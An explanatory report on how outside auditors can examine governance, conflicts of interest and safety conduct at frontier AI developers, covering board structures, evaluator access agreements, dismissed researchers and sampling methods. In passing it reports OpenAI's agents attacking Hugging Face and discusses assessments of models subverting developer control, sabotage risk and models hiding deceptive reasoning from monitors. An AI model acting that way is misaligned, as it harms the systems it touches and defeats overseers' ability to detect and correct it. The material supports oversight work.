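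The overlap has since shrunk slightly. OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment work, would join its board and the safety committee, but would be only a non-voting observer at the Group. This appears to meet OpenAI's commitment to have a second director who serves only the Foundation. Christiano also advises the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. The recusal removes the most obvious conflict, but an auditor should still ask whether he will advise the government on general standards that OpenAI would have to meet, and whether he has kept any equity from his time at the company, which he left in 2021.

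Other directors have business ties. Not For Private Gain reports that David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards after the restructuring, each run a company that OpenAI profiles as a customer on its website. A customer may want new models quickly, but it also suffers if they misbehave, so it isn't obvious which way these ties would influence the two directors. Bret Taylor chairs both boards and has his own AI company, Sierra, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter published by the *Harvard Law Review* in 2025. He has promised to recuse himself wherever OpenAI and Sierra might overlap, and the auditor can ask for a list of the meetings he left.

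The Foundation has a large financial interest in the Group's growth. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the closing and close to $200 billion by September 2026, and it will receive more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. OpenAI presents this as a way to align the nonprofit's resources with the company's success. But the Foundation is also responsible for stopping a dangerous release, and it would lose money if the delay hurt the share price. The directors can't keep the Foundation's money, and a catastrophe would hurt the share price too, which makes the conflict milder. It is still an institutional conflict of interest as the Institute of Medicine defines it.

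The safety committee also needs staff. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help it oversee the company. Such staff could exist without being publicly disclosed, and an auditor with access could check by requesting a payroll list. If the Foundation has no such staff, the committee probably depends on information from the managers it oversees.

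### Anthropic

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing required before it could sell shares to the public, two bodies will divide control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects and removes a majority of the board. Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven co-founders, will have 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors.

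Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder has one vote in Founder LLC and held between 241 million and 245 million ordinary shares at the end of September 2026. The other founders can therefore outvote Dario Amodei, the chief executive, although one of them is his sister Daniela, the company's president and board chair. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The pledge reduces what they stand to gain personally from a release, but the remaining 20% is still a fortune, and a founder may care a great deal about how much goes to charity.

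The trustees have better incentives than the founders, but it is less certain that anyone can make them do their job. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that trustees serve one-year terms and elect one another. According to Anthropic's lawyers, the company and large, long-standing groups of shareholders can sue to enforce the trust. These shareholders have little reason to sue trustees who let a profitable but unsafe model through, though they might well sue trustees who cost them money.

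The trust's power over the board also has limits. The filing states that the trust "generally" has authority to elect and remove its directors, and an auditor should find every exception to that authority. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the full filing that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Even an honest, independent trustee might not know when a test result should stop a release.

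Under the 2025 Anthropic policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards went to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who shared their decisions with the board and the trust. The researchers couldn't tell whether this officer was meant to make risk decisions or check other people's. Staff could report breaches to the officer anonymously, and Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement agreements that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public. Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026, so an auditor must redo the list of who has power over releases using the current version.

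The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that the board now has a safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Stelling and colleagues' score of 25% predates this information. The auditor should read the committee's charter to see whether it can stop a release or only receive reports. Daniela Amodei sits on the committee that handles board nominations, which a Nasdaq exemption permits because the trust controls the board. She may therefore have a say in who oversees her and her brother, though the trust can limit this by choosing its own candidates.

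Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic and supply it with computing power. Google also competes with it. The filing describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by strategic business partners, so such partners have little formal control. Yet *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, and Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. A company needs revenue from new models to pay bills that large, so it is under pressure to release them even if its suppliers never vote or contact it. The auditor should read the supply contracts for minimum payments, termination rights and any dates tied to a launch.

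The table grades the main conflicts at both companies from public information. An auditor with internal records might change several of these grades.

| Conflict | Likelihood of undue influence | Harm if it occurs | Evidence that could change the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI directors on both boards | High | High | Minutes showing that the Foundation overruled the Group |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake in the Group | Medium | High | Directors' pay terms; the Foundation's spending plans |
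| OpenAI directors who run customer companies | Low to medium | High if they vote on releases | Size of the contracts; records of recusal |
| Paul Christiano's government role | Low | Medium | Exact scope of his recusal |
| Anthropic founders' shares and votes | High | High | Limits on share sales; the trust's record of removing directors |
| Daniela Amodei's place on the nominating committee | Medium | Medium | Who proposes the trust's candidates |
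| Anthropic's suppliers that hold shares | Medium | High | Payment and termination terms |

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Public documents reveal much less about the other leading developers. Google DeepMind belongs to Google, so an auditor has to trace release decisions up through a much larger company. Its framework, which scored 12% on governance, mentions "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them, so an outsider can't fully list who may stop a release.

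Meta scored 15%. Its framework gives clear criteria for release decisions and mentions a leadership team involved in them, but it doesn't establish a board committee on AI risk. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive, controls a majority of shareholder votes, so an auditor should ask who could overrule him. The Straits Times reports that Meta resisted for years shareholders' attempts to raise the issue of children's safety, before it agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it. Founders who are free of shareholder pressure can ignore warnings as well as resist demands for profit.

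xAI, now part of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, scored 16%. It did well on protection for whistleblowers, with 75%, but got only 10% for its rules on release decisions and nothing for reporting risks to senior management or the board. The Straits Times contrasts Anthropic's seven-founder arrangement with SpaceX's stock market listing, which concentrated power with Musk. An auditor would have to trace his interests across several companies, and would need access to do it, since the framework offers so little.

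These low scores don't show that the three companies are worse run than OpenAI. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have strong internal practices and publish little about them. An auditor who can see only public documents should report that the structure is unclear and leave it ungraded.

### Pressure from staff and suppliers

Most of the protections at OpenAI and Anthropic shield directors from shareholders. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, shareholders are the wrong people to guard against. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the phrase "amoral drift" to describe how public companies tend to drop their social commitments over time, because directors fear a takeover by someone who promises higher profits and believe the law obliges them to maximise shareholder value.

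As private companies, OpenAI and Anthropic have not had many scattered shareholders to push them in this way. But they have employees and suppliers with equity, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders". Like shareholders, superstakeholders want profit, but they can also cripple the company by quitting or cutting off its computing power.

The main evidence is OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. The nonprofit's board, which had no shareholders to answer to, dismissed Altman. According to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), nearly 670 of about 700 employees signed a letter three days later threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Microsoft, a major investor whose servers OpenAI depended on, had promised them all jobs. Altman was back within five days of his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him were gone.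 A few months later, employees sold shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

An auditor who accepts this argument should add key employees and suppliers to the list of those who can affect a release, even if no document gives them a vote. The chapter also considers a remedy in which companies could grant more shares when they meet safety goals and fewer when they don't. One difficulty it finds is that safety is hard to measure, so whoever measures it gains power over pay. Another is that some harms would appear only years after the shares had vested. If a developer has such a scheme, the auditor should find out who measures safety.

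OpenAI defends its structure in *Built to benefit everyone*, where it claims to have "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry". That is the company's opinion of itself, but research on similar firms offers it some support. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites studies of foundation-owned companies, which are more common in Europe. These companies have been fairly profitable, and scholars think foundation ownership helps them resist short-term pressure and keep to their mission. The same research suggests that this works better if the foundation's directors keep some distance from the company's managers. By that standard, OpenAI's shared directors are a weakness, and appointments such as Christiano's are an improvement.

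In its filing, quoted by The Straits Times, Anthropic defends founder control by saying its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It also warns investors that its structure could lead to decisions against their financial interests. Anyone who buys shares after that warning will find it harder to complain when the company delays a product. But both defences mainly concern shareholders and don't fully answer the argument about staff and suppliers. A stock market listing could help a little, since employees who sell their shares have less to gain from the next release.

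The events of 2023 are also disputed. The chapter's account depends on employees having acted largely to protect their equity, which it acknowledges is speculation. In their letter, the employees accused the board of undermining the company's mission and lacking the competence to oversee it. Many of them may have believed this and also wanted to protect their shares, and no auditor could determine how much each motive mattered.

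### Arguments for relying on structure

The main reason to examine a developer's structure is that nobody can observe a motive directly, and people often don't know how far money has affected their own judgement. Rules on conflicts of interest therefore address the conditions under which people decide. A judge who owns shares in a company steps aside from its case, and nobody has to prove that the shares would have changed the verdict. An auditor can likewise recommend that the head of safety's pay shouldn't depend on a launch, without accusing her of anything.

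A conflict of interest does not prove wrongdoing, and a report that merely lists people's shares may harm honest staff. A graded report is less open to this objection because it separates the conflicts that could affect a dangerous decision from the rest. Even so, the auditor should state that a high grade describes a risk, and should put any allegation about what someone did in a separate section with its own evidence.

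Auditors can also see a developer's structure before anything goes wrong. The overlap between OpenAI's boards was public in October 2025, nine months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, and an auditor could easily have recommended more independent directors then. It is unclear whether those directors would have prevented the attack, because the public doesn't know what the safety committee had heard about earlier warnings.

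But a committee's power to halt a release is worth little if the committee would never use it. Kolter has testified that his committee at OpenAI formally asked for delays twice, so the power has had some use there. The events of 2023 raise a worse possibility, that directors may use a power they clearly have and fail. For each power on the list, the auditor should therefore ask who would resign if someone used it, which supplier could withdraw, and how long the company could operate without them.

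Finally, charters and share registers are relatively trustworthy evidence because a company can't easily rearrange its ownership for an inspection. OpenAI's restructuring followed nearly a year of talks with two attorneys general, while a new safety policy may take a few people a week to write. Reporting lines are easier to change. A chief executive can move the safety team under a different manager in an afternoon and move it back once the auditor has left, so the auditor should ask for dated versions of reporting lines and budgets covering at least a year.

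Informal power is harder still to trace, because no document records it. No organisation chart from early November 2023 would have shown that OpenAI's employees could reverse a decision of the board. But some of the sources of that power were documented, including the employees' equity and the company's dependence on Microsoft. An auditor who had traced both would have had reason to doubt that the board could act alone. The auditor can also interview a dozen people separately, ask whose objection would really stop a release, and compare their answers with the list drawn from the documents. The list is wrong if most of them name someone who isn't on it.

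## Choosing the auditor and agreeing access

An auditor investigating a developer's conduct gets most of the evidence from the developer, which usually also chooses the auditor and may edit the report before publication. The terms they agree before the work starts therefore limit the value of this evidence, however careful the auditor is. Evidence about the developer's structure depends less on these terms, because some of it is in public documents such as stock market filings.

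Suppose the invented developer described earlier hires an auditor and gives her the test logs but not internal messages. It also picks three employees for her to interview with a manager in the room. She would find and report that staff ran only twenty-eight of the forty required tests. Without fuller access, she probably wouldn't learn that the head of safety had asked for time to run the other twelve and that the company had refused.

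No rule, including the White House Accord, settles these terms. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. They also warn that evaluators often get little time and limited access to models and information.

### Terms to settle before the work starts

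Whoever commissions the audit should get written answers to the following questions, and the auditor should publish the answers with the report.

- Who selects the auditor? The managers who run releases have the most to lose from a critical report, so a board committee is a better choice and an outside body is better still.
- Who pays, and can the payer hold back money or future work? A fee fixed in advance gives the company less leverage than the prospect of a renewed contract.
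- Who sets the scope? The auditor should be able to widen it after finding something unexpected, such as an unreported incident.
- Which staff can the auditor interview, and how privately? Managers who approve each name or sit in on the conversation will know who said what.
- What can the company redact? The contract should contain a closed list of categories, because "confidential information" could cover almost anything inside a developer.
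- Can the auditor disclose a redaction and dispute it? Otherwise readers won't know that some of the evidence is missing.
- What happens to employees who talk? They need written permission to share internal information with the auditor, and protection if they approach the auditor themselves.

Evaluators have published conditions of their own. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access to developers and protection from retaliation. Reuters also reports that in October 2026 METR proposed that developers allow evaluators to interview staff privately, publish promptly and disclose any redactions or limits on access. According to Mother Jones, METR would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure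 for experiments on unreleased models as an employee studying similar questions.

Redactions are especially hard to agree on because a company's most valuable secrets may also be what a reader needs to judge a model's risks. Reuters saw one contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Developers have reason to be cautious, since an evaluator's staff could take secrets to a rival and a precise account of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. Attackers also target evaluators. METR's *Updates* disclose two security incidents at METR in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, although METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

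An investor writing in Financial Express proposes that an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold, and that the published version record any material disagreement. This would take the decision away from the company that a finding might embarrass. Someone would still have to choose the reviewer, but that is a smaller problem because the reviewer would judge only whether a passage is dangerous to publish.

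### The auditor's own conflicts of interest

An auditor's primary duty is to report accurately. Fees, future work and continued access are secondary interests that could influence even an honest auditor's report. The auditor should disclose these interests as fully as it does the company's conflicts.

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by taking no money from AI companies. It relies mainly on donations, and can't accept them from employees of frontier developers. An earlier rule was less strict. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that individual employees could donate, with limits such as excluding senior decision-makers and keeping these donations below half of METR's funding. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need a developer's money to survive.

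METR needs access to developers' models. Its *Featured Research* states that it accepts no compensation for risk assessments, but that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free tokens, the units in which developers meter use of their models. METR describes the free tokens as significant and uses them for both research and evaluations. A developer that withdrew them could make METR's work much harder without breaking any financial agreement.

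Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair compensation, as part of building a field that resembles larger, established industries. The argument has some merit, because an evaluation field that relies on donations may stay too small for the job. Donors can also have preferences, and a foundation that worries about AI might prefer an alarming report to a reassuring one. Whether a fee creates a serious conflict depends largely on who controls it.

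Goodfire may have had a different kind of interest. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. If that is accurate, the refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but an auditor whose client might become its owner should disclose this in its audit report. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work for OpenAI anyway.

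Access can influence even an evaluator who takes no money. Rumman Chowdhury, who leads the company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood Research, the nonprofits whose staff investigated the Hugging Face breach, disclosed that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. This worry shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. They stood by their findings and said that OpenAI's feedback hadn't led them to remove anything else important to their conclusions.

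But evaluators can criticise a developer and keep their access. In May 2026, METR (2026) found in a review that part of an Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, the report relied on a survey of model use that METR thought provided little evidence about overall risk, because of problems with its sample size, questions and framing. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator. This is only one case, and an auditor can infer little from it about how other developers would react to a worse finding.

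### Anthropic and METR

METR tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR had no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and that nobody should consider the work an audit.

The terms were still in dispute in autumn 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said evaluators should publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were seeking strict control over publications as recently as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently softened its position in some of the talks.

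Anthropic announced its agreement with METR a week later. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic said it can't veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents or practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing the redacted information.

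Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. This could matter more than a formal interview programme, because an employee may mention a problem that METR would not have thought to ask about.

Reuters reports that the agreement puts customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture off limits to METR, while UA.News describes them as categories that Anthropic can redact from a report. An evaluator who has seen something but can't publish it is in a much better position than one who never saw it. Excluding privileged information could also hide conduct, because companies often ask lawyers to investigate serious incidents. The contract should therefore say whether METR can get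 the underlying facts from another source.

METR's agreement is in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in this tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. When Anthropic describes a future report as independently assessed, readers should check the assessor's tier.

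Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objects that large banks get teams of examiners with rotating staff and decades of established process. He argues that six people will spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of internal documents. The arrangement also differs legally, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, while Anthropic chose METR and invited it in.

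### OpenAI and its four assessors

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November cover separate, fixed assessments by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims, including that training didn't give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control and that models haven't attempted subversion during internal use. Apollo will publish two reports, which will also list the questions it couldn't assess.

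Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR can choose its own priorities and experiments, but only within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI acknowledges that this is less than the broad survey of misalignment METR proposed. METR may also assess OpenAI's monitoring if the two sides agree on the scope.

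The rules on interviews restrict an auditor of conduct the most. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. This would make it very hard for an employee to report a problem with a manager privately.

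Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. There is a reasonable case for this rule, since an auditor shouldn't publish office rumours as findings. In the invented release, if a tester told Apollo that her team had nine days instead of three weeks, Apollo could confirm it from the logs. But if she said that the head of product had told her in a corridor to stop asking for more time, Apollo could publish that only with the company's attestation. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the audit's conclusions. Several refusals on the same subject would themselves be informative.

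| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose all four and in many cases approves each team member |
| Payment | METR takes no pay but uses free tokens | Same policy at METR; Apollo Research favours fair pay for evaluators |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Fixed questions about training, models, tests and monitoring |
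| People and time | Six METR staff inside the company | Apollo: six people for four months; Transluce: six weeks |
| Internal systems | Roughly the access of Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, data and records; no internal Slack |
| Conversations with staff | Staff encouraged to share information as with colleagues | Apollo: pre-approved staff, with OpenAI told about other contacts |
| Publication | No veto over METR's findings | Apollo: two reports; Transluce: nothing public on internal-only models |
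| Redactions | Narrow categories, which METR may dispute publicly | Apollo: confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

METR appears in both columns with the same staff, funding and methods. It will be able to draw broader conclusions about Anthropic than about OpenAI only because the contracts differ. Readers comparing the two companies should be careful, because METR is more likely to find embarrassing conduct at the company that gives it more access.

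The table also compares Anthropic's highest tier with a first phase at OpenAI, which makes Anthropic look better. SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Apollo has stronger publication rights. OpenAI can't demand a cut just because it dislikes a finding, and Apollo can explain how a cut affects its conclusions.

### The September pledge

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company, and would give them "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the November terms fall well short of this. She said the scopes are very narrow, only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

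Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main function. He also welcomes the agreements, calling the partners credible and noting that nobody forced OpenAI to sign them.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak with staff who aren't on the approved list, and they can request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors are getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims they will examine.

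The critics are right about access, because an employee who could speak only to approved colleagues and couldn't read Slack would struggle to do most jobs at the company. OpenAI is correct that there are no agreed standards, but Altman made his promise without them, and Anthropic signed a broader agreement.

Mowshowitz's claim about scope is also largely correct. Apollo will read records of how OpenAI intervened in training, which will reveal some of the company's conduct. A second Transluce assessment, planned for early 2027, comes closest to auditing conduct. It would include information on how test results affect release decisions, so it could show whether OpenAI acts on bad results. But nobody has been assigned to check whether staff kept each commitment in OpenAI's safety framework, so a board that wants to know this will have to commission another audit.

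### Three dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face breach, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. The three then published a letter urging the company to keep working with outside researchers and warning that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

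Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. According to The Indian Express (2026), he believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI instead cited her access to an executive's email, which she had needed for earlier work and couldn't get the IT department to remove.

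OpenAI said a thorough investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It described a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the letter covered, and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI also said the three had broken policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. In a statement on X, OpenAI agreed with the letter's recommendations and repeated its commitment to embedded assessors.

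The public evidence doesn't show what information the researchers mishandled, if any, who received it, or whether OpenAI kept other employees who had done similar things. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can have a valid policy, find a real breach and still enforce the policy more strictly against people it finds troublesome. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private. This is normal and also protects employees, but it leaves outsiders with no evidence to check.

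An auditor with access could learn much more. The internal file should show when the investigation began and who started it, and the auditor could compare the start date with the dates when the researchers raised concerns. The auditor could also check how the company treated other breaches of the same policy. With the researchers' consent, the auditor could do most of this without publishing private details.

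The dismissals affect later audits even if OpenAI's account is accurate. An employee who knows that Korbak lost his job after talking to METR, and doesn't know why, has good reason to say as little as possible to the next assessor. If staff then report no problems in interviews, that is weak evidence that there are none. Before interviews begin, the company should state in writing what staff may share with the auditor, and it should tell the board committee before disciplining anyone who has served as a contact. The contract needs to include these protections because even the audit that Illinois will require from 2028 does not cover the state's whistleblower rules.

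### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how much these terms can matter comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran it with the state's environmental regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Certain industrial plants in Gujarat had to submit yearly pollution audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor, much as an AI developer might.

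The researchers divided 473 plants at random into two groups. In one group, plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff then visited a random sample of these plants to repeat the auditors' measurements, which is called a back-check. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

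Under the old system, many auditors reported emissions just below the legal limit, regardless of the plant's actual emissions. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when the true share was 59%. Auditors under the new arrangements were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied.

Plants with independently assigned auditors also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest fall relative to the usual variation between plants. The reductions came mainly from the heaviest polluters. Honest reports had consequences because the regulator could penalise or close a plant that exceeded the limits.

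The experiment shows that auditors' reports can change a great deal when the audited company stops choosing and paying its auditors. The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment can't show which had the largest effect. Adopting only one of them would probably have a smaller and less certain effect.

### Applying this to a small field

The problem was easier in Gujarat. Another engineer can check a pollution reading against a legal limit within weeks, whereas an AI auditor may have to judge whether a release committee took a warning seriously, and competent people could disagree about that. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants, so the regulator could compare auditors' results in a way that isn't possible with a handful of AI developers.

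Qualified auditors are also scarce. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include leading developers. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and that technical standards for testing dangerous capabilities are lacking. It describes developers as deciding when to bring in assessors and how deeply to involve them. The scarcity is real, but developers benefit from choosing their assessors, so they have an interest in presenting that arrangement as normal.

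Choosing an auditor at random makes little sense when only three or four organisations could do the work. A draw might assign a specialist in biological weapons to examine a company's release procedures. But an outside body could pick from a short list after removing organisations with serious conflicts of interest. It could also choose at random which releases the auditor examines and which employees it interviews. Random interviews would also protect people who want to talk, since managers couldn't tell a volunteer from someone chosen at random.

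Some precautions developers want would make the shortage of auditors worse. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion included barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If this rule applied to whole organisations, METR would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI. Applying it only to individuals would protect secrets nearly as well and leave more auditors available.

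Central payment is much easier to apply to AI, because it doesn't require more auditors. Developers could pay into a fund that a regulator or another outside body manages, and the fund could pay a fixed fee for each audit. The cost would be small for companies of their size. METR could continue to refuse payment for its assessments, while evaluators that need the income would no longer depend on the company they examine. The fund should also buy model access, or free tokens would still give developers leverage.

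Back-checks also work with only a few organisations, if the developer keeps its logs. A second evaluator could rerun a sample of the first one's model tests, or reread the records of one release in five to see whether it reaches the same conclusion. Neither evaluator should know in advance which parts the other will check. The first would then have a reason to be careful that doesn't depend on pleasing the developer, and readers would know to distrust conclusions on which the two differed widely.

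## Testing what the company did

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes two ways an outsider could examine a developer's conduct. The outsider could check whether the company follows its safety framework (a compliance review) or judge whether the framework and the way staff apply it are enough to contain the risk (an adequacy review). Anthropic and G42 have committed to commissioning compliance reviews. A compliance reviewer doesn't have to know how dangerous a model is, so the review is possible even where experts disagree about the danger.

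### From promises to records

The auditor first rewrites each public commitment as a statement that could be false. The invented developer's promise of forty simulated break-ins becomes "For every model released this year, including models for internal use, the test logs contain forty completed attempts dated before the release." A single release with only twenty-eight attempts would make the statement false.

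Many real commitments are harder to restate. Stelling and colleagues found the twelve frameworks they graded so vaguely worded that it was difficult to tell whether companies had kept their commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, faced the same problem with eight promises that AI companies made to the US government from 2023 onwards. They split the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording. Some of these are still very broad, such as whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams. An auditor with inside access could narrow that question by asking whether the team has ever delayed a launch. The auditor should settle on the test before seeing the evidence and, if no fair test exists, should report the commitment as untestable, not as kept.

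Companies also rewrite their policies, so the auditor has to judge each decision against the version in force at the time and needs dated copies to do so.

For each claim, the auditor then finds the record that would settle it. The best records are those made at the time by a machine or by someone with no stake in the outcome. In the invented case, the release committee wrote in its minutes that twenty-eight tests were enough, but the test logs and computing bills show when testing stopped. It helps to start from a release and check that the required tests took place, and also to start from the logs and look for tests whose results the company never published.

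An audit should also cover delayed and cancelled releases. An auditor who looks only at released models sees only cases where every objection failed or nobody raised one. A delay shows what kind of concern was serious enough to stop a launch and how long the company waited. At OpenAI, the first cases to examine would include the two times Zico Kolter says his committee asked for a delay. If a company has never delayed a release, its models may have stayed well below every threshold, or its staff may have learned not to object.

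Interviews fill the gaps in the records. Specific questions work better than general ones. A tester can explain what happened to tests that are missing from the records, but will probably give a polite answer if asked about the company's safety culture. The auditor should interview staff before they have read the company's official account.

Finally, the auditor compares the findings with what the company told the public, looking for omissions as well as errors. The invented developer's published score was correct, but the company did not mention the missing tests.

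### How many decisions to sample

A developer makes few major releases, so an auditor can examine all of them. It makes far more decisions of other kinds, such as waiving a required test, granting access to a model's weights, or closing an alert without action. The auditor examines a random sample of these, and the size of the sample limits what a clean result can prove.

Suppose staff broke the rules in a share *p* of decisions. A decision picked at random has a probability of 1 − *p* of being clean, and the probability that *n* such decisions are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor chooses the largest acceptable probability *b* of missing the problem altogether, sets (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to *b*, and solves for the sample size:

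*n* = ln(*b*) / ln(1 − *p*)

The auditor needs to check 59 decisions to have at most a 5% chance of missing a breach rate of 5% (ln(0.05) / ln(0.95), rounded up). A breach rate of 10% requires only 29 decisions, but a rate of 1% requires 299.

By the same arithmetic, a clean sample may rule out little. An auditor who finds no breaches in 60 decisions can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 5%. If the company made 2,000 such decisions that year, it could still have committed nearly 100 breaches. If it made only 80, the same sample would be much stronger evidence, ruling out three or more breaches at the same confidence.

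The formula works only if the auditor samples decisions at random from a complete list and recognises any breaches among them. A list that the safety team compiled for the audit may leave out awkward cases, so the auditor should build one from the systems that staff use to release models or grant access. The formula also gives every breach equal weight, although skipping a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons matters far more than filing fifty forms late. A sensible plan is to examine every decision above some level of seriousness and sample the rest.

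### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has tested Anthropic's claims about itself by reviewing several of the company's risk reports. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text, an internal review, and sample data from earlier tests. METR's task was to criticise Anthropic's argument, and it didn't build its own case.

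Early on, METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, because its own conclusions would depend on them. Among other things, the checklist asked Anthropic to confirm the following:

- Nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently hide a dangerous ability.
- Nobody had penalised the model for writing out thoughts about deception, since a penalty could teach it to hide them.
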